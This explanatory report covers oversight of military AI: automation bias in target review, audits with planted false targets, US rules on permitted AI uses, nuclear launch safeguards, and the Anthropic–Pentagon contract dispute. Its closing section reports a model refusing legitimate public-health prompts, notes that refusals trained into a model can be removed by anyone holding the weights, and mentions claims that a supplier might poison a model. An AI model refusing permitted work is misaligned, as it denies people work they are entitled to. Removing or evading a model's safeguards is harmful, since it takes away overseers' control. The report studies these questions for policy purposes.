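Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In the standard military example, which predates modern AI, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified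 the plane as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. By the defence analyst Paul Scharre's account, the crew had meant only to bring the launchers to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. So the Tornado's destruction is the better test of human approval, since its crew did decide to shoot. (Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot whose plane a Patriot radar had locked on to fired at the battery and damaged the radar.)

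The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would usually have been wrong.

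Experiments can separate automation bias from the confusion of a battle. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten planes. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Automation bias did not fall steadily as knowledge of AI increased, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident.

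Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the 2022 sample. They counted only the easier rounds, where participants could see all three features and check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
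| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is more useful than the first for judging a reviewer. The percentages in the first row appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, which makes the bias look smaller. The third row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues call it "algorithm aversion", meaning unwarranted distrust of a machine, but judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already correct.

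The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). In the experiment, that description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to an assurance they couldn't check. Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it might be outside the experiment.

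The 8.3% figure does not measure the failure rate of a real targeting cell. The cadets looked at pictures for very little course credit, and the experiment could not test errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the software raised no alert. The cadets also had accurate information, which the reviewers of the Minab site may not have had.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their own job. This is encouraging, because targeting officers are experts doing their own job, but few experts in other jobs have to work at the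 pace of target review in the Iran campaign.

Better software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. A military would therefore have to measure its reviewers' performance again after a software upgrade.

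### Freedom to refuse

Less public evidence exists on whether officers can refuse to approve a strike. Few militaries would admit to forbidding refusal, and the pressures against it are mostly informal. If Abraham's sources are right, an Israeli officer who rejected names from Lavender's list was second-guessing a list the army had already approved for use. The "expediency" that CNN's sources described also suggests that somebody thought re-verifying would take too long.

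Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who accepts the algorithm's recommendation is then following headquarters' orders rather than showing a psychological bias, so training the operator would not fix the problem.

The Cove's article imagines an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software. The commander has never met the people who built the target file, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to speak. The article proposes that the adviser ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and that riskier strikes require a second approver. It also reminds officers that they can refuse to authorise a strike.

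A reviewer can examine the design of the approval screen. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation to a superior, a tired officer will tend to approve. The reviewer could also ask what happened to the officers who refused most often, and whether someone else later approved the targets they had turned down.

### Measuring the quality of review

Measuring how long reviewers take, how often they refuse, and how many planted errors they catch would help to show whether they assess strikes before approving them.

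**Review time** is the easiest measure to collect, provided that the system records when an officer opened and closed each file. It is most useful for finding approvals that were too fast to be careful. If the imagery takes 40 seconds to load and the officer approved the strike after 15, the officer did so without looking at it. Long reviews prove much less, since an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. If a commander sets a two-minute minimum, officers may just wait two minutes before approving.

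The **refusal rate** is harder to interpret. A rate close to zero could mean that the nominations are excellent or that the reviewers accept everything. Useful and useless reviews can also produce the same rate. Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If the reviewers refuse 50 of the wrong targets and none of the good ones, their refusal rate is 5%, and 50 of the 950 approved targets (5.3%) are wrong. If they instead refuse 50 targets at random, their refusal rate is still 5%, but they remove only five wrong targets on average. That leaves 95 wrong targets among the 950 approved (10%), the same share as before the review.

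What matters is the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject. With the same 1,000 nominations and no good targets refused, it has this effect:

| Catch rate | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 of 905 | 0.6% |

A force cannot tell from its ordinary records what share of wrong targets its reviewers catch, because it often learns that an approved target was wrong only after the strike, and sometimes never learns. An independent team can measure this share with **planted false targets**. The team inserts nominations that it knows to be wrong, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airport security managers similarly add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners inspect.

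The number of planted errors determines how much the test can prove. Suppose an army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its reviewers catch at least 95% of errors. The smallest test that can show this has 59 planted errors, and the reviewers must catch all of them. If their true catch rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all *n* errors would be 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and falls below 5% at 59. If they miss one, the army needs a larger test, in which they catch at least 92 of 93. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% would take a perfect score on 299.

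These numbers assume that each planted error is a separate test and that the errors resemble real ones. If the team plants only obvious mistakes, a perfect score is weak evidence that reviewers would notice a school listed in the database as a naval base. To test whether reviewers look beyond the main file for such errors, the team could leave an outdated label in that file and put a recent photograph in another system that the reviewers can open.

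The test must also be set up so that nobody attacks a planted target. It is safest to run it in an exercise or on old cases, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care than usual. Mixing planted targets into live work gives a more accurate result, but the software must block any strike on them, even after an approval. Many commanders would understandably refuse to put false targets into a live system during a war. They could do it in the weeks beforehand, when staff are already building target lists but strikes have not begun.

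### People make mistakes without AI too

Supporters of AI targeting can reply that these objections hold AI to a standard that people never met. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of wrongly distrusting a machine, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. An analyst without AI could also have approved the Minab site from the same outdated record.

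This is a good reply, but it needs supporting data, and the few public figures do not all show the machine doing better. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60% and human analysts' at 84%. Those figures predate the current software and do not measure how well analysts perform with Maven, as the military intends them to work.

A fair comparison would use several hundred past or simulated cases in which investigators have established the truth. Researchers would randomly assign some cases to teams working without AI and others to teams working with it, giving both the same deadlines and access to the same intelligence. A third group of cases would go to the software alone, to show whether the human reviewers add anything. Researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because a team can avoid hitting schools by refusing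 every strike.

The result would also have to account for scale. Suppose a staff without AI approves 100 targets a day and 10% are wrong, while a staff with AI approves 1,000 and 5% are wrong. The second staff's error rate is half as high, but it attacks 50 wrong targets a day instead of 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether, without AI, the force would have attacked the other 900 targets more slowly or not at all.

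## Government lists of permitted and prohibited uses

Requiring a person to approve each strike limits how a force makes decisions. Governments also limit what their forces may use AI for, often by listing permitted or prohibited uses.

### Three ways to write a list

A government can permit only the uses it names, prohibit only the uses it names, or permit every lawful use. The choice matters most for uses that the drafters did not foresee.

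Suppose an intelligence officer has a model that transcribes intercepted phone calls, and realises it might also be used to guess from soldiers' voices which of them are frightened enough to desert. No rule mentions this use. If the government permits only named uses, the officer has to get approval first. If it prohibits only named uses, the officer can start immediately. The same is true if it permits any lawful use, unless a lawyer objects, and the officer may not think to ask one.

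The choice also affects how much work a reviewer has to do. With a list of permitted uses, any logged use not on the list is a breach. With a list of prohibited uses, the reviewer has to search everything the force did for anything on the list. If the only test is lawfulness, the reviewer needs a legal opinion on every doubtful case.

Lists of permitted uses are slow to update and hard to write for a chatbot. Nobody could predict every task that users of GenAI.mil might give it. Drafters would have to write broad entries such as "summarising documents", which would also permit summarising a file on a possible target.

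The closest thing in US law to a list of permitted and prohibited uses is a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it requires a Pentagon team to create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by 40 specialists could be exempt from the compulsory assessment.

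### The 2024 framework

The most detailed American list came from the Biden administration in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in "national security systems", the computers that the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely for exercising legal rights such as free speech
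- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a "lawful and justified reason"
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
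- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions

Few of the nine entries were complete bans. Two forbade things that were already unlawful, and the entries on casualty estimates and intelligence reports allowed a use under certain conditions. The officer listening for frightened soldiers would probably have claimed a lawful and justified reason. All nine entries also applied only when an agency used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, so a reviewer would have had to establish what somebody searched for and why.

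A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt with safeguards. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and tracking people in real time by biometrics alone. Immigration appeared on both lists because AI could influence a decision on someone's status but could not make the final one. The framework also had a general test for unforeseen uses. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, human rights or national security, among other things. A dangerous new use would therefore have required safeguards without being listed, provided the agency admitted that it met the test.

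Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to train operators and guard against automation bias. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system "to the extent practicable". The evaluator could be the agency's Chief AI Officer, whose duties included removing barriers to the responsible use of AI. Only that officer could waive the safeguards, and one permitted ground was that a safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. Each waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed.

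Agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. Defence and intelligence chiefs had to publish how many waivers their organisations had issued and how many were active. These records would have given an auditor a lot of evidence, but nearly all of them went to officials in the executive branch. The framework also gave nobody a right to sue over a breach.

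**The framework is no longer in force.** On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but that phrase almost certainly covers it, because the Biden administration wrote the framework to carry out the rescinded memorandum. Some of the old entries may survive for a while in agencies' own rules, which the agencies must now revise.

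The new memorandum has a much shorter list. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The last entry adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. Trump also ordered a more detailed policy and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. The annex could contain firmer limits, but the public would not be able to check.

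Opinions differ on how much the change matters. The White House says in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that Biden's memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies now have little guidance on protecting rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the new memorandum as part of a more cautious turn by an administration that had given AI companies a fairly free hand.

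*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the memo. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, because both presidents made human commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. That fairly describes the principles, but the loss for verification is considerable, because the inventories and waiver counts were dropped along with the framework. The replacement policy could restore some of this, since Trump asked for it to resemble the rules for civilian agencies, which have their own inventories and category of high-impact AI.

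### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon had already moved towards the third kind of rule. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

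There is a reasonable case for this. A company writes its usage policy mainly for the public, and a model that refuses to discuss explosives is no help to a bomb-disposal team. Many people would also prefer that elected governments, rather than software suppliers, decide which lawful operations an army may carry out.

The "any lawful use" contract term removes the supplier's limits but leaves the government's own in place. Directive 3000.09 still applies to a weapon that runs on a model bought under that term. But Defense One (2026) read the change more broadly, to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to any use of force, rather than a higher standard specific to AI.

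Other parts of the strategy support that interpretation. Hegseth told the department's AI office to align all existing AI policy with the memo, and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that this turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

The board's powers make the legal form of a limit important. The Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo. They are "not a department instruction", according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of them (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The board could presumably waive them without telling anyone outside the Pentagon. Waivers of Directive 3000.09 are more visible because Congress requires an unclassified notice stating the reasons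 and expected duration. Only Congress can remove a limit written into law.

### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

The ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the clearest entry on any of these lists, and it has wide support. It is also relatively easy to check, because a launch order passes through a fixed procedure. An inspector with the right clearances could trace each step and look for any way a launch could happen without a person acting.

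The 2024 framework required a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That requirement lapsed with the rest of the framework's list, and the public text of the June 2026 memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.

A statutory provision that Congress passed in December 2024 remains. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The provision makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this to a position that the US and Chinese presidents share. The section is a statement of policy that uses the word "should". It sets no penalty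 and does not require anyone to inspect the launch system or report on it.

In 2026 senators proposed firmer wording. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have banned AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to "execute" a launch. The committee's ban will become law only if the negotiated bill that the committee released in December includes it and passes.

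The wordings are consistent on whether a machine may decide on its own to start a nuclear war, but they differ on the steps before and after that decision.

| What the software does | 2024 framework (rescinded) | Section 1638 (in force) | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of incoming missiles | Human in the loop | Allowed, with "particular care" | Not covered |
| Selects nuclear targets | Human in the loop, if critical to the decision | No specific limit | Not covered |
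| Advises the president to launch | Human in the loop, if critical to the decision | No specific limit | Not covered |
| Decides to launch | Prohibited | Contrary to US policy | Prohibited |
| Authenticates or carries out the president's order | Human in the loop | Must not compromise safeguards; human action required | Probably not covered, as the decision has been made |

Section 1638 deliberately leaves room for AI in early warning. Congress wrote that AI could strengthen warning networks and make planning more efficient. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep final authorisation.

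Suppose warning software reports that 200 missiles will arrive in 12 minutes, planning software offers three responses, and the president picks the one a chatbot recommends. This complies with the Senate draft, and probably with section 1638, because a human made the decision. But if the warning was false, the president had almost no way to find out. An officer who approves a bad target from an outdated file has the same problem.

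Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee's draft left that ban out. Extending the prohibition to warning or advice would be much harder. Nuclear warning already relies on computers, and a rule against software that "informs" the president would need to specify which software it covers and how much influence that software may have.

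### Lists in other countries

Britain's 2022 Defence AI Strategy promised "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, however its strategic systems use AI. Like section 1638, that promise allows software to warn and advise. China's 2022 paper on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons amounts to a very narrow list of prohibited weapons.

The European Union's AI Act has a list of prohibited uses that resembles parts of the 2024 American framework. For example, it bans software that infers people's race or political opinions from biometric data, and it restricts emotion recognition at work and in schools. But the act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore use a tool that an employer cannot, unless national law forbids it. If the police use the army's tool for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies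 to them.

### Testing the wording on two hard cases

In the first case, a military intelligence unit buys phone-location records covering a million Americans from a data broker. An analyst asks a model to find everyone who attended certain protests and rank them by how likely they are to threaten a nearby base. In the second case, a model ranks 500 buildings in a foreign city by their value as targets. Officers choose targets from the top of the list, and a pilot bombs them.

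| Rule | Bought location data | Target ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Prohibited if based "solely" on protected activity; otherwise probably high-impact | Allowed with safeguards, if the ranking is a principal basis for strikes |
| June 2026 memorandum | Prohibited if "unauthorized or unlawful" | Not prohibited |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket | Prohibited without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | Not covered, because a person fires |
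| List of permitted uses | Prohibited until approved | Prohibited until approved |

In the surveillance case, the framework's weak point is the word "solely". If the analyst adds another factor to the search, such as an old arrest, the unit can argue that it is no longer tracking people solely for protesting. The Senate bill avoids most of this problem because a reviewer could pick 50 names from the results and ask for the written legal basis for each. A search that started with a million people would probably have none. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's text was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills.

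Under the June memorandum and the contract language, the purchase is permitted only if it is lawful, which is disputed. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available data. So a unit could track a million people's movements and still comply with a ban on unlawful surveillance, as its own lawyers understand the law.

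Most of the rules do not cover the target ranking because they were written for weapons or domestic surveillance. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it, and the Senate bill's limit on lethal force applies only to autonomous weapon systems. The 2024 framework was better suited to it because it included a general test for high-impact uses. If the model also estimated how many civilians each strike would kill, the framework's entry on casualty estimates would have required rigorous testing and a trained person responsible for the estimates.

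Under a list of permitted uses, neither project could go ahead until somebody approved it, but the wording of the approval would then affect whether a reviewer could find a breach. If an official approved "ranking buildings for further surveillance" and officers began to bomb buildings on the ranking, a reviewer could prove the breach by matching strikes to rankings. If the official had instead approved "prioritising sites of interest", the same strikes would not breach the approval.

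### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough point out that it already holds commanders responsible for AI-assisted strikes. Lists of AI uses also go out of date, and they can forbid a tool that would have reduced harm, such as a model that might estimate civilian casualties better than a tired officer. Horowitz supports governing military AI by keeping people responsible and accountable, but adds that this works only if those enforcing the rules respect institutional checks.

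The opposing argument is that legislators and judges made much of the law when some activities took too much labor to be practical. If an analyst needed ten minutes to study one person's movements, a million people would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A legislature had little reason to forbid analysis on that scale, but a model might complete it over a weekend.

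Each side has a point about a different area of law. The law of armed conflict mostly governs the effects of an attack and the care attackers take, so it applies fairly well to new tools. American privacy law depends heavily on how the government obtained information and places fewer limits on what the government then does with it. Cheap analysis is therefore a bigger problem for surveillance rules than for bombing rules.

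Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, also asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress gets to decide what "lawful" means. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute, along with the means of holding agencies to it.

If existing law is the only limit, checking a use of AI requires the government's legal opinions as well as its logs. A reviewer who knows that a unit searched a million location records cannot tell whether it broke the rule without the department lawyers' interpretation of *Carpenter*, which may be classified. Supporters of "any lawful use" could make the standard much easier to verify by giving those opinions to the congressional intelligence and defence committees.

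Applying a list of named uses takes less legal judgement but more record-keeping. Each use needs a label recording its purpose, and someone independent has to check that the labels are accurate. The list also needs regular revision. Auditors could help by counting the uses that fit no entry, since Congress could see from a rising count that the list was becoming outdated.

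## Use restrictions in contracts with AI companies

A company that sells an AI model to a defence ministry can write its own use restrictions into the contract. The US military used Anthropic's Claude models under such restrictions until early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that the company drop the last two. The lawsuits that followed put on public record what an AI supplier can see and do once its model runs on military systems.

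### Two restrictions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

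In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", similar to the one Hegseth's January strategy later required in all AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons. He objected to surveillance mainly because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected to them mainly because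 current models were not reliable enough to run them. A better model could remove that objection, but it would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He also pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

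### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which excludes a supplier from sensitive national security systems. He also barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

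Hegseth's formal designations rested on two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026), so each court ruled on a different designation.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked the designation and the wider bans for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington DC | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
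| 27 August | Federal district court, California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington DC | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

In California, District Judge Rita Lin examined the four-page memo justifying the designation, in which Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, which the government did not dispute. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no basis for suspecting this and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing "I think we are very close here".

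The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the government's judgement in wartime. MeriTalk reported that in April the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The September ruling also relied on how Claude works. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulation.

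The two courts disagree more about the government's motive than about the technology. The California court gave the most weight to the fact that Anthropic cannot access a model the Pentagon is already running. But Anthropic can decide before delivery what a model will refuse to do, and the majority in Washington treated that as a legitimate worry.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

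A court win for Anthropic might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because even Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose other suppliers. On 10 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, 90% of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic. Vincent reported a day later that the department expected to move the rest by October.

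### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached a deal covering classified systems on the day of the blacklisting and published parts of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract itself lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", with some qualifications.

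The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a different standard from human control, and does not ban any category of autonomous weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the clause forbids only what the department had already forbidden.

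OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the published language with Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law, and concludes that OpenAI's claim appears to be wrong. The wording supports that conclusion, at least on weapons. The contract cites the directive's version by date only in a sentence about testing. The ban itself depends on what law or policy "requires", so it could shrink if the Pentagon loosened the directive.

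The original surveillance clause was even looser. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could leave room for monitoring millions of people under some constraint. On 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to growing scepticism by promising to amend the deal, Space War reported. The new text forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic spying on Americans. A second sentence extends this to deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

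A military unit that used the model to pick out protesters from purchased location records would probably breach the clause added by the amendment, even if its own lawyers thought the purchase lawful. Its best defence would rely on the word "intentionally" in that clause, if it could claim that it was looking for foreign agents and identified the protesters by accident.

Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government. The two clauses OpenAI published as the new language do not mention the NSA, although the company says any work for these agencies would need a new agreement.

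Google and xAI presumably accepted the same basic term. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use", as the January strategy required. By June the Pentagon was testing Google's and xAI's models alongside OpenAI's as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Agreeing to "any lawful use" does not determine whether a supplier also keeps its own filters or runs the model itself. OpenAI negotiated both and says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

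### How a supplier can enforce a restriction

A supplier has roughly five ways to enforce a limit on use. They differ most in how much of each still works when the customer runs the model itself, on a network the supplier cannot access.

| Method | What the supplier can see on a classified network | What is left if the customer runs the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Nothing, unless somebody tells it | The promise, and the right to stop supplying |
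| Refusals trained into the model | Nothing, since the refusals happen out of its sight | The refusals, until somebody works around or removes them |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Flagged material, if its cleared staff may read it | A filter that the customer controls |
| Hosting the model | How much the customer uses it, and perhaps the prompts | No means of watching or cutting off use |
| Cleared staff on site | Whatever the customer shows them | Only what they learned before leaving |

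Anthropic relied mainly on contract terms to restrict military use of its model. The district court found that, for military work, the company's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic delivered the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and the Pentagon and cloud providers tested it before putting it to use. After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test and approve before using.

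Without access to the prompts, a supplier learns about a breach only if somebody mentions it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still listed the question in his memo as one of the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. But asking a business partner was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out whether the military was keeping to its terms.

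The supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps refusing them even on a computer with no outside connection. This is the easiest method for both sides to test before deployment, because the customer too can give the model forbidden tasks and check that it refuses.

A model deciding whether to refuse a request can judge only the material in front of it. If an analyst asks it to list the phones that were near a town square on a certain evening, it cannot tell whether the analyst is looking for protesters or a missing soldier. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners then corrected the problem. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has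 learned, can usually remove refusals with further training.

Filters are separate programs that score each prompt or answer and then flag or block it. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, had a filter that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the filter could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI says it will run and update its own filters on its classified deployment, and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

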